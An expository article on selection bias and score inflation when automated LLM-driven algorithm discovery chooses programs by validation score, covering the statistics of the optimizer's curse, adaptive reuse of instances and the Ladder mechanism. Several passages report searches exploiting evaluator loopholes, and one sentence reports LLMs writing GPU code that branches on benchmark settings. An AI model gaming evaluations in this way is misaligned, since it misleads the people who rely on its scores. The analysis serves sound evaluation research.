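# Selection bias when LLM-written programs are chosen by validation score

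## How automated algorithm discovery generates and chooses programs

Automated algorithm discovery uses computer search to write new programs for a stated problem. In the form that has spread since 2023, a large language model (LLM) writes many candidate programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each one, and the search returns the program with the best score. Researchers have used this method to find mathematical constructions, packing rules and data-centre scheduling rules.

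When automated algorithm discovery scores programs on a small sample of problems, the top-scoring program tends to do worse on new problems than its score suggests, because a high score can reflect luck on the sample or a close fit to it, as well as merit. Statisticians call this selection bias. Its size depends on how the search generates, scores and keeps programs.

### The generate-score-select loop

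A person first writes a task description, which contains a starting program and an evaluation function. The starting program may be trivial. The evaluation function is code that runs a program and returns a number. Suppose the task is to plan delivery routes. The starting program might always pick the nearest unvisited address as the next stop, and the evaluation function might run a program on 30 delivery maps and average the quality of the routes. Each map is an *instance*, or one concrete problem to solve.

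Next, the LLM receives a prompt with the task and, usually, a few earlier programs and their scores. It responds with a *candidate*, which is a new program or an edit to an old one. The evaluator runs the candidate on the instances, scores each result and combines the scores, typically by taking the mean. Candidates that crash, exceed their time limit or return invalid answers are discarded or score zero.

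The search then keeps or discards the candidate according to its score, and uses the programs it keeps in later prompts. The simplest version keeps only the *incumbent*, the best-scoring program so far, which a new candidate must beat. More elaborate versions keep a varied pool of programs so that the search does not get stuck on small variations of one idea. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the user stops it, and the search returns the program with the best score.

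The current line of systems began with Google DeepMind's FunSearch. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) had an LLM rewrite one short function at a time. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the lower-scoring one first, and a blank third version for the model to fill in. Their results took on the order of a million LLM samples. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), edits whole code files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to general use in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

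### A concrete case: distribution-aware programming

Problem instances from a single source tend to share structure, as when a delivery firm plans routes every morning in the same city and from the same depot. A program that exploits this structure can run much faster than a general-purpose solver. In *Distribution-Aware Programming*, Koganti, Mishra and colleagues (2026) built a version of the loop for this situation. They treat the source as a probability distribution over instances and give an LLM agent a sample from it. The agent then writes a specialised solver in ordinary code that makes no LLM calls.

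The experiments tested the method on 21 targets: seven optimisation problems, each with three hidden distributions of instances. In one travelling-salesman target, for example, the cities lie along two nearly parallel lines, so the best tours go up one line and back along the other. The agent is given the problem and the scoring rule but has to work out the pattern from the sample.

Each target has 64 training instances, 32 validation instances and 500 test instances. The LLM may inspect the *training instances*, or receive detailed feedback on them, while it writes programs. Scores on the *validation set*, which some papers call the selection set, decide which candidate the search keeps. The *test set*, also called the held-out instances, plays no part in writing or choosing programs. Programming competitions similarly keep some instances private. In this system, training and validation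 are less separate than their names suggest, because the agent receives both sets. The test set, the optimal answers and the rule that generates the instances stay hidden from the agent.

To build a candidate, the LLM first states a hypothesis about the structure the instances share. It then writes an analysis program that condenses the 64 training instances into a short summary. Finally, it writes a solver that takes this summary and a new instance as input. The evaluator runs the solver on the training and validation instances.

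Candidates are ranked by their mean quality on the validation set. Quality is the ratio between the optimal answer and the program's answer, oriented so that 1 is optimal. For example, if the shortest possible tour is 90 km and the program returns one of 100 km, its quality is 0.9. An invalid answer gets 0. Ties go to the candidate with the higher optimality rate, which is the share of instances it solves optimally, and any remaining ties go to the faster candidate. A candidate with mean quality 0.991 therefore outranks one with 0.990 even if it is a hundred times slower. That difference is small for a set of 32 instances, where a single invalid answer can lower the mean by up to 1/32, or about 0.03.

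The search runs for several rounds. Between rounds, it keeps the best candidate for each broad kind of hypothesis, so that one early leader does not displace the other kinds. The LLM refines these candidates using their scores and examples of their failures. At the end, the search selects the best candidate from all rounds, including the first.

This search is small compared with FunSearch's, averaging 22 LLM calls per target. The chosen solvers reached a mean quality of 0.971 on the test instances. Those instances were not used to choose the solvers, so selection did not inflate that figure.

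### Checkable objects and reusable solvers

Choosing the best-scoring program adds no bias when the search's output is a single object and the check covers everything claimed about it. FunSearch's best-known result is an example. It is a cap set, a collection of points in a grid with three values per coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only four of their 140 runs found it, which would be a reason to distrust the best run if the score were a noisy measurement. But anyone can go through the set's 130,816 pairs of points, work out the one point that would complete a line with each pair, and confirm that it is not in the set. The result of this check does not depend on how many programs the search tried.

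The object can itself be an algorithm. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of single numbers, where the standard method needed 49. A finite calculation shows that the algorithm is correct for every pair of matrices, so it doesn't need to be tested on a sample. During scoring, Novikov and colleagues rounded the numbers in each candidate algorithm to the nearest whole or half number, so that one that was only approximately correct could not pass.

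The check has to be complete. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that some high scores came from loopholes in their evaluators. One source of loopholes was code that tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. An object can then pass the check without solving the problem, and a search for the highest score tends to find such objects.

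Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, each program looks for one good object within a time limit, and its score is that of the best object it finds. Only that object matters afterwards, and it can be checked. In generalizer mode, the program has to work for every problem size n, but the evaluator can test only some values of n. A high average score on those values is evidence that the program works for the others, but not proof. For a family of constructions called Kakeya sets, the researchers supplied proofs derived by an AI system. A second system translated the proof for a three-dimensional case into a form that a computer could check, and the mathematicians checked the proofs for four and five dimensions by hand.

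Such proofs are rarely available for programs in practical use, where the claim is about average results on future instances. FunSearch also produced a program of this kind, a rule for online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and the program must assign each to a bin immediately. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved the rule on generated instances and, after the search, tested it on separate benchmark datasets. On one of these it used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 5.81% for a standard rule called best fit. Google DeepMind's announcement of the successor system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. That figure describes the rule in production, so it is a better basis for a claim about average results than the score that got the rule selected.

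*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on computer systems suits the loop particularly well because the field has reliable evaluators. Researchers can judge a new scheduler by running it on a predefined set of workloads and measuring the result. That measurement is accurate for the workloads in the set but only an estimate for future ones. How good the estimate is depends on how well the set represents future workloads and on how the search used the set.

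### True performance, inflation and selection loss

A program's *true performance* is its expected score on a new instance from the distribution it will meet in use. If s(p, x) is the score of program p on instance x, then true performance is

μ(p) = E[s(p, x)],

the average over all instances that the distribution can produce, weighted by how often each occurs. For most practical problems nobody can compute it. What people have instead is the validation score V(p), the mean of s(p, x) over the validation instances, and the test score T(p), the same mean over the test instances.

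If all instances come from the distribution of use, and the program was fixed before anyone looked at them, both means are unbiased estimates of μ(p). Their typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of instances, so a mean over 500 instances is about four times as precise as a mean over 32. Once the search has picked a program because its V(p) was high, V(p) is no longer an unbiased estimate for that program, but T(p) still is.

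Suppose a search for a routing program produces two candidates, A and B, whose true performance is known precisely from a very large test set.

| Program | Validation score | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Candidate A | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Candidate B | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The search returns B. *Inflation* is the chosen program's validation score minus its true performance, here 0.90 − 0.83 = 0.07. In practice, researchers estimate it as V(B) − T(B), where T(B) is B's score on a test set.

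*Overstatement* is a program's gain over the starting program on the validation set minus its gain on the test set. B gains 0.10 on the validation set but only 0.04 on the test set, so the overstatement is 0.06. This is smaller than the inflation because the starting program's validation score was also 0.01 too high. If the validation maps happen to be a little easy for every program, inflation rises, but the effect largely cancels out of overstatement. Papers on algorithm discovery usually report a gain over some baseline, so overstatement is more relevant than inflation for judging their claims.

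*Selection loss* is the true performance lost when the search chooses a worse candidate because it scored higher on validation than a better one. For example, if the search chooses candidate B, with a true performance of 0.83, over candidate A, with 0.85, the loss is 0.02.

A program's score can be inflated without any selection loss. If A's true performance had been 0.82, B would have been the right choice and the selection loss would be zero, but the inflation would still be 0.07. B is also a real improvement on the starting program despite its inflated score. The usual practice of testing only the winner reveals the inflation but not the selection loss, because A is never tested. Correcting B's score doesn't undo the loss from choosing B over A.

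### Why a validation score can exceed later performance

Part of the gap is due to chance. Two equally good programs will get different scores on 32 instances because each happens to suit some instances better than others, and the program with the top score is more likely than the rest to have been lucky. This effect grows with the number of candidates, and it would occur even if someone had written them all before seeing any scores.

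In real searches, earlier scores influence how the LLM writes later candidates. Scoring those later candidates on the same instances is called *adaptive reuse*. If an edit raises the score by luck, the search keeps it, and later candidates build on it. This can happen even if the LLM never sees the instances, because the scores alone carry information about them.

*Tailoring* is program content that helps on the scored instances or settings and not on others. A routing program might contain a constant that suits only the 30 maps it was scored on, or a special case for an odd one-way street on one of them. Adaptive reuse can produce such content bit by bit, but an LLM that can read the instances may write it at the first attempt. Tailoring takes some care to identify in distribution-aware programming, because the aim is to specialise. A solver that exploits the fact that cities lie along two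 rails is using a property of the distribution, which new instances will share, whereas a tailored solver relies on accidents of the sampled instances, which they will not.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the kind of instances used to score a program and the kind it is later run on, as when a firm scores its routing program on summer traffic and runs it in winter. It can lower performance even when there is only one candidate program and so no selection. An ordinary test set does not detect it. The 500 test instances in each of the 21 targets come from the same distribution as the training and validation instances, so a good result on them does not show how the program would perform on instances from a different source. Koganti and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

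## Why the best score among many candidates is too high

In some searches, the LLM writes all N candidate programs before any are scored. The evaluator then runs each program on the same n validation instances, and the search returns the top scorer. Koganti and colleagues included such a search among their baselines. Google's Gemma 4 independently wrote five solvers for each target, and they used the validation set to choose one. This kind of search avoids the additional bias caused by adaptive reuse.

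### Luck in a single score

A program's validation score is its true performance plus an error:

V(p) = μ(p) + ε(p).

The error arises because the n instances are only a sample. For a program fixed in advance, the error averages zero over all possible samples. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the program's score across instances.

Suppose a routing program's quality varies between maps with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the validation set has 32 maps, the number of validation instances per target in distribution-aware programming. The standard error is then 0.10/√32 = 0.0177. For a single program, the score is an unbiased but rough estimate of true performance, landing within 0.018 of it about two times in three.

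### The expected maximum

Suppose next that all N candidates have the same true performance μ. Their scores then differ only by luck, and the search returns the luckiest. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, each one equals the standard error times a standard normal draw Z, so the top score is

μ + (σ/√n) · max(Z₁, …, Z_N).

The average of this over many searches exceeds μ by

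expected inflation = (σ/√n) · κ(N),

where κ(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. One draw averages zero, so κ(1) = 0. For larger N, the maximum lies below a value z only if all N draws do, which has probability Φ(z)^N, where Φ(z) is the probability for a single draw. Averaging over that distribution numerically gives the values below. The last column applies them to the routing example.

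| Candidates N | κ(N) | Expected inflation, standard error 0.0177 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.057 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.086 |

If 100 routing programs all have a true performance of 0.85, the highest validation score among them is 0.894 on average. Comparing that score with the starting program's true performance of 0.85 would show a gain of more than four points, even though the search had found no better program.

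Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, roughly doubling between 10 and 1,000. The textbook approximation √(2 ln N) shows this slow growth but is too high for small pools. For four candidates it gives 1.67, while the exact value is 1.03, as Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Inflation is also inversely proportional to √n, where n is the number of instances. To reduce it from 0.044 to 0.01 with 100 candidates, the routing firm would need about 630 maps.

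The decline with √n does not require the candidates' errors to be independent. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña prove it for normal errors with any pattern of correlation between candidates, and show that it holds approximately for other errors with finite variance when n is large. They also show that the leader's expected lucky surplus, summed over instances, grows fastest at the start, so that after 8 maps it is already half of what it will be after 32.

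Validation sets are often small. *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of tuning prompts, where an optimiser may choose among about ten prompts using about 30 validation questions. At 75% accuracy, the standard error on 30 questions is 7.9 percentage points, so by the formula, the best of ten equally good prompts with independent errors would score about 12 points too high. On a tweet-classification task, the paper's four strategies for writing prompts scored between 73.3% and 80.0%, a difference of two questions that luck could easily produce.

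The effect is much older than program search. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes it for decision analysis, in which a firm estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate on average. With three equally good options, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard errors, which is κ(3).

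A short proof, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, needs neither normal errors nor equal candidates. Call the winner w and the truly best candidate b. The winner has the higher score, so V(w) ≥ V(b). The best candidate has the higher true performance, so μ(w) ≤ μ(b). It follows that

V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The left side is the winner's inflation, and the right side is the error of one particular program. Which program that is does not depend on the scores, so its error averages zero. The winner's inflation therefore averages at least zero, and exactly zero only when luck never affects the choice.

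### Candidates that differ in merit

Real candidates are seldom equally good. Suppose that true performance varies among them with a standard deviation τ, again following a normal distribution. Scores then vary for two reasons, merit and luck, and their standard deviation is √(τ² + σ²/n). The winner's score exceeds the average candidate's by κ(N) times that amount. The part of this lead that is real is

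τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

If merit varies as much as luck, half of the winner's lead over the average is real. In the routing example with τ = 0.0177, scores have a standard deviation of 0.025, and the best of 100 candidates scores about 0.063 above average. Better routing and luck each account for about 0.031 of that lead. On new maps the luck averages out, so the winner's score falls about halfway back towards the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

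With the same numbers, choosing by score still makes sense, because the top scorer is truly better than average by 0.031, while a program picked at random from the 100 would be no better than average. The truly best program would be better by 0.044, so the selection loss from using a noisy score is 0.013. The top score exaggerates the real improvement by a factor of two. A larger search increases both the real lead and the luck, and with 1,000 candidates each would be about 0.041. The winning score therefore becomes more inflated as the search grows, but that is not in itself a reason to try fewer programs.

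Hu and Tang tested this division into merit and luck on LLM-written candidates. They had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and scored every rewrite on 600 questions that the search had not used. They then treated some of the 600 as a mock validation set, chose the best of each four on it, and used the remaining questions to measure how much of the winner's lead over the group average was real. With 16 validation questions, the real share ranged from 1% to 51%, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and validation sets of 8 to 256 questions, the formula's prediction of this share was off by 0.064 on average. Because the prediction used estimates of merit and noise from the same runs, the test shows that the formula has the right form, but not that a user could have forecast the share in advance.

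What matters is how large the gaps between candidates are compared with the noise. Smith and Winkler worked this out for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Their original figures came from a faulty simulation and made the curse fade too quickly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, replaced them:

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard errors | Expected inflation, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the best option |
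|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper had put the inflation for a gap of one standard error at 0.22, less than half the correct value. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a simulation study of randomised experiments, likewise found that the bias is largest with small samples, large noise and near-ties, and small when one option is clearly ahead.

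Program searches sometimes produce clear winners. On Koganti and colleagues' travelling-salesman targets, the best solver after one round of search ran about 8.7 times as fast on test instances as the first solver the LLM had written, and by the fourth round the best ran 40.6 times as fast. Luck in the choice of 32 instances would rarely change which solver wins when the gap is that large. Luck matters most late in a search, when the remaining candidates are all decent and differ by a percentage point or less.

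De la Pena and colleagues prove that, for given errors, the top score exceeds the best candidate's true performance by the most when all candidates are equally good. Inflation is the gap between the top score and the winner's own true performance, so it also includes any selection loss. In the example with real differences, the top score exceeds the best program's true performance by about 0.018, and the selection loss of 0.013 brings the inflation to 0.031.

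### Candidates that resemble one another

So far we have assumed that the errors are independent, which is unrealistic for programs scored on the same instances. If the 32 maps happen to be easy, every program scores too high. Two programs that use nearly the same method will also do badly on the same maps.

Suppose the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ. Each error can then be split into a part common to all candidates and a part of its own:

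ε = (σ/√n) · (√ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · Z).

W is the same for every candidate, so it has no influence on which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the Z terms compete. The expected inflation becomes

(σ/√n) · √(1 − ρ) · κ(N).

A correlation of 0.75 between the candidates' errors halves the expected inflation, because √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5. For the 100 equal routing programs, it would fall from 0.044 to 0.022. At a correlation of 1, all candidates receive the same error, so choosing among them adds no inflation.

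LLM rewrites resemble one another. In Hu and Tang's runs, error that candidates did not share made up 44% to 60% of the variance in their measured gains over the instruction they were meant to replace. If the rewrites were equally good, luck would inflate the best score by 66% to 77% as much as it would with independent errors.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, a preprint from August 2026, studied the question with much larger pools of 105 to 111 prompts each. It tested two small language models on three text-classification tasks and recorded which prompts answered which items correctly. It then drew 1 to 100 prompts and 20 to 200 items from these records, picked the prompt that scored best on those items, and compared that score with the prompt's accuracy on fresh data. The bias grew with the number of prompts and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the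 number of items. On Subj, a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, the best of 100 prompts on 100 items scored 8.8 percentage points too high.

The preprint also estimated that each pool was equivalent to about 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates. These low counts imply that real pools have less bias than the textbook case of independent candidates, because fewer independent draws give fewer chances for a lucky score. The preprint's own comparison also suggests this, since a correction that treated every prompt as independent overshot badly. Its abstract, however, describes correlation as a reason why real pools have more bias than the textbook case.

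Those effective counts should not be put directly into κ(N). The standard error of an accuracy on 100 items is at most 5 points, so the best score among three or four independent, equally good prompts would be inflated by about 5 points at most, but the observed inflation was 8.8. One of the preprint's two estimators is a participation ratio, which measures how evenly variation is spread over independent directions. In its usual form, it counts a large pool in which every pair correlates at ρ as about 1/ρ² candidates, whatever the pool's size. A correlation of 0.53 gives a count of 3.5. Yet by the formula above, the inflation for 100 such candidates is √0.47, or 69%, of what it would be for 100 independent ones, which comes to as much as 8.6 points. A pool with a small effective count by this measure can therefore still produce a large inflation.

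LLM-written prompts were the least varied, with 0.017 to 0.041 effective candidates per actual candidate, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for both hand-written prompts and mechanical variations. Group size probably explains part of this difference. An effective count cannot fall below 1, so a ratio of 0.017 requires nearly 60 prompts, which is more than half the pool. Adding similar prompts to a group also lowers its ratio.

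Similar programs also differ less in merit, so a hundred near-copies would give a trustworthy top score but almost no improvement. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) tests LLM agents that devise signals for investing. Over 28 runs, those with less similar proposals tended to end with better collections of signals (rank correlation −0.43). Signals proposed in the same round had a mean correlation of 0.31 and 0.37 for two GPT models and 0.54 and 0.62 for two other models. The errors in the signals' scores may be more or less strongly correlated than the signals themselves.

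### A guarantee for every candidate at once

The expected maximum describes an average search and assumes normal errors. Learning theory offers a cruder statement that holds for any scores between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of N candidates has a validation score within

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))

of its true performance. This is the finite-class bound, "class" being the set of programs under consideration.

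The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability of an error larger than t to at most 2·exp(−2nt²) for a single program fixed in advance. The probability that at least one of N programs has an error this large is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, and so at most 2N·exp(−2nt²). Setting this limit equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound. It covers all N programs at once, so it covers whichever one wins.

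For 100 candidates, 32 instances and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.36. The expected inflation in the routing example was 0.044, about an eighth of that. Most of the difference comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which must hold even when every score is either 0 or 1. Such scores can have a standard deviation of 0.5, five times the 0.10 in the example. Requiring 95% certainty accounts for less of the difference, because with independent normal errors the winner's error in the example stays below 0.058 in 95% of searches. Adding up the probabilities also ignores any correlation between candidates, so 100 near-copies count as 100 separate chances of a large error. The bound is a useful guarantee because it needs few assumptions, but it is a poor estimate of how inflated a particular score is.

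The bound grows slowly with N, as the expected maximum does. A million candidates raise it from 0.36 to 0.52. N can therefore count every program a search could have returned, instead of only those it scored. Koganti and colleagues use this version in their theoretical analysis, which concerns runtimes instead of quality. There are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs of at most ℓ bits, so the bound can be written in terms of the maximum program length. Code of realistic size requires many instances. For all programs of up to 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, a guarantee to within 0.1 on a score between 0 and 1 would take about 277,000 instances.

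A good proposer avoids the bias that comes from choosing among many candidates. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn a hidden yes-or-no rule from examples, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime. Its method, LLM-PV, splits 200 labelled examples into 100 for training and 100 for validation. An LLM sees the training examples and writes up to five programs, and the method returns the one with the fewest validation errors. Because the LLM receives no validation results, the programs count statistically as fixed before scoring.

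The alternative is to try every program up to some length. With ten symbols and a maximum length of 20, there are about 10²⁰ programs. On 100 validation examples with δ = 0.05, the bound for 10²⁰ candidates is 0.50, which is useless for a yes-or-no task where guessing is right half the time. For five candidates it is 0.16. The number of examples needed for a given bound grows with the logarithm of N, so five candidates need only about a ninth as many examples as 10²⁰, and the reduction in computation is far larger.

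A small pool is useful only if it contains a good program. Singhal and colleagues analyze this using p, the probability that a single proposal is good. To be 97.5% sure of at least one good program, a search needs 6 proposals if p is 0.5, and 368 if p is 0.01. In their experiments, GPT-5-Thinking with tools found programs that scored 100% on 10,000 separate test examples for 10 of 13 tasks. Without tools, but with the same number of proposals and the same selection rule, it did so for only one task. On a task based on the cryptographic function SHA-256, the chosen program was no better than guessing even with tools. The best of five such programs would still have an expected validation accuracy of about 56% if their errors were independent.

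The bound alone doesn't explain the successes. The full guarantee in the paper doubles the error term, because the winner may look better than it is while a good rival looks worse. With five proposals and 100 validation examples, the guarantee allows the chosen program an error rate up to 35 percentage points above that of a good program. A perfect validation score is much stronger evidence. A program that is wrong on 4.5% of inputs has only a 1% chance of getting 100 random examples right, so the chance that any such program among five gets a perfect score is at most 5%. If the search had tried 10²⁰ programs, a perfect score would rule out only error rates above 39% with the same confidence.

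### Skewed scores and noisy runtimes

An average over 32 instances is approximately normal when no single instance can dominate it, but runtimes often violate this condition. Suppose a solver usually takes 0.01 seconds but hits a 360-second time limit on 1% of instances. (Koganti and colleagues assigned 360 seconds to baselines that timed out.) Its true average is 3.6 seconds. Yet 72% of samples of 32 instances contain no timeout, and on those the solver appears about 360 times faster than it is. The measured times in those samples also show almost no spread, so the standard error calculated from them is far too small. A search that picks the fastest of several such solvers will almost always pick one that had no timeouts in the sample.

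Inflation is less of a danger for quality scores because they cannot exceed 1. The score of a program with a true quality of 0.99 can be inflated by at most 0.01. The solvers of Koganti and colleagues averaged 0.971 on the test instances, so their average inflation could be at most about 0.029, however the search was run. The normal formula can overstate inflation near this limit.

Extreme differences in merit cause a different error. Some of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's experiments were catastrophically bad. A few programs this bad make τ large, so the formula attributes most of the winner's lead to merit, even though they had no chance of winning. If nine programs are equally good and a tenth always crashes, the scores vary widely, but the choice among the nine depends only on luck. When Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution of merit with the one they had observed, the average error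 of their predictions fell from 0.064 to 0.034.

Runtimes also vary when the same program runs twice on the same instance, because other processes compete for the machine. If this timing noise has standard deviation σ_t and the evaluator times each instance r times, the standard error of the average is

√(σ²/n + σ_t²/(n·r)).

Repeated timing reduces only the second term. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) makes a similar separation for LLM benchmarks, where a model can answer the same question differently each time. It shows that collecting several answers per question makes the benchmark score more precise. Neither kind of repetition changes which instances or questions are in the sample.

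Suppose timing noise and the variation between instances each have a standard deviation of 0.10 on the evaluator's speed scale. With 32 instances and one run each, the standard error is 0.025, and the best score among 100 equally good programs is inflated by 0.063 on average. Ten runs per instance lower the inflation to 0.047 but require ten times as many runs in total. Even unlimited runs per instance would leave 0.044, all of it from the random draw of instances. Timing 64 different instances once each also gives 0.044, with only twice as many runs as the original setup.

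## What happens when the same instances are reused

The formulas for the best of N candidates assume that all N programs are written before any is scored. In most searches, the LLM writes new programs after seeing earlier scores on the same instances. This adaptive reuse can inflate the best validation score well beyond what the formulas predict.

For a program fixed in advance, the error in the validation score averages zero because the average covers every possible sample, favourable or not. Suppose instead that the LLM adds an elaborate trick to its routing program only after a simple version of the trick has raised the score on the same instances. On samples where the simple version happens to do badly, the LLM never writes the elaborate program. The elaborate program is therefore scored only on samples that already favour it, so its error no longer averages zero.

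Reusing instances also increases the number of programs a guarantee has to cover. Suppose a search runs for ten rounds and the evaluator reports only whether each candidate beat the incumbent. Suppose also that the LLM's random choices are fixed, so the same results always lead to the same programs. There is then one possible first program, two possible second programs (one for each result of the first), four possible third programs, and so on, for a total of 1,023. The search writes only ten of these, but the guarantee has to cover them all because which ten it writes depends on the validation instances.

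### A search that improves nothing but its score

Suppose a delivery van can drive each route clockwise or anticlockwise. On half of all maps, the clockwise route has a quality of 0.95 and the anticlockwise route 0.75. On the other half, these values are swapped, and nothing on a map shows which half it belongs to. Every rule for choosing the direction therefore has a true performance of 0.85.

The starting program always drives clockwise. The search sorts maps into eight groups by an irrelevant feature, the remainder when the number of addresses is divided by eight. In each round, it reverses the direction for one group. The evaluator compares the new program with the incumbent on 32 validation maps and returns only whether the new one scored higher. Suppose each group contains four of these maps. If anticlockwise suits three of the four, the reversal adds 0.0125 to the score and the search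 keeps it. If clockwise suits at least half of them, the search drops the reversal.

After eight rounds, the program uses the direction that works better on most of the validation maps in each group. The validation score is then 0.038 too high on average, while true performance is still exactly 0.85. The bias grows as the groups get smaller. With 32 groups of one map each, 32 comparisons are enough to identify the better direction for every validation map, and the score reaches 0.95. The table compares these results with the best score among the same number of equally good programs written in advance. The count includes the starting program, and the programs' errors are assumed to be independent.

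| Comparisons | Inflation from this search | Expected inflation with fixed programs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.100 | 0.037 |

Among fixed programs, the winner benefits from a single lucky draw. Here every comparison uncovers a small piece of luck, and the search adds the pieces together. As long as each group holds several maps, the inflation after k comparisons on n instances is about

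0.8 · σ · √(k/n),

where σ is again the standard deviation of quality across maps, 0.10 in this example.

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof for a similar attack that compares each candidate with a fixed reference program instead of the incumbent. If the arbitrary choices can move an instance's score by half the scale in either direction, six one-bit comparisons on 48 instances inflate the score by at least 3 points out of 100 on average, and by about 14 in simulation. The attack requires programs that can tell instances apart by some feature. Code can usually do this, and LLMs have, without being told to game the score, written GPU programs that branch on benchmark settings.

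An older version comes from machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predicted labels and see their score on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a contestant who submits k random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Each kept list matches slightly more than half of the hidden labels used for scoring by luck, and the vote combines these slight advantages into a large one, again of order √(k/n). In the paper's simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The vote scored well above chance on those 4,000 but only at chance on the other 8,000.

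The same inflation can come from ordinary data analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was not too small in either, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier can beat 50% on new data of this kind, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set, where the standard error of an accuracy is half a percentage point. The holdout set gave little protection despite its size, because the analyst used it both to choose among thousands of attributes and to score the result.

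### Counting the feedback

There is nevertheless a limit to how far any search can go, and it depends on how much the search learns about the validation set. If the evaluator's answers amount to k bits in total, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers. With the LLM's random choices fixed, each sequence leads to one final program. Those 2^k programs do not depend on the validation instances, which only determine which of them the search returns. The finite-class bound therefore applies with N = 2^k. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final program's validation score is within

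√((k · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

of its true performance. Dwork and colleagues prove a general form of this argument, in which any undesirable outcome becomes at most 2^k times as likely as it would be for a program fixed in advance. The argument makes no assumption about how clever the proposer is or whether it is trying to cheat.

With n instances, the error bound grows as √(log N / n) for N fixed programs and as √(k/n) for k one-bit answers with feedback. With 32 instances and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.36 for 100 fixed programs but 1.07 for 100 one-bit answers, which is useless for a score between 0 and 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 415 instances in the fixed case and 3,650 with feedback.

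The route-direction search nearly reaches this worst case. If instance scores range from 0 to 1, σ can be as large as 0.5, and with σ at that maximum the search gains about 0.4 · √(k/n). For large k the bound is about 0.59 · √(k/n), so a better analysis could lower the bound by at most about a third.

Real evaluators usually return more than one bit per candidate. A count of successes on 32 pass-or-fail instances has 33 possible values, or about five bits. Gallego calculates how richer feedback affects the guarantee for a GPU benchmark with three test configurations per task. The LLM receives a 64-bit speed measurement for each configuration, or 1,920 bits over ten rounds. Certifying the result to within a tenth of the score range would take about 67,000 configurations, compared with 530 if the LLM received one bit per round. Most of the 1,920 bits are probably trailing digits that no LLM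 uses, so that total is an upper limit on what the search could have learned.

When the LLM can read the validation instances, as in distribution-aware programming, it can tailor a program to them before receiving any score. Counting bits of feedback therefore cannot bound how much the program overfits to those instances.

### The Ladder

One way to keep k small is to answer less often. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, but it works for program search with almost no change. The evaluator stores the best score released so far. When a new candidate beats that score by more than a set margin η, the evaluator releases the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and stores it as the best. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the contestant learns only that the submission did not clear the margin.

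Scores lie between 0 and 1, and each release raises the best score by roughly η or more, so there can be only about 1/η releases. A list of the rounds with a release and the scores released is enough to reconstruct everything the contestant has seen. The maximum length of this list grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions. With η = 0.1, it is about 132 bits for 50 submissions and about 300 bits for a million.

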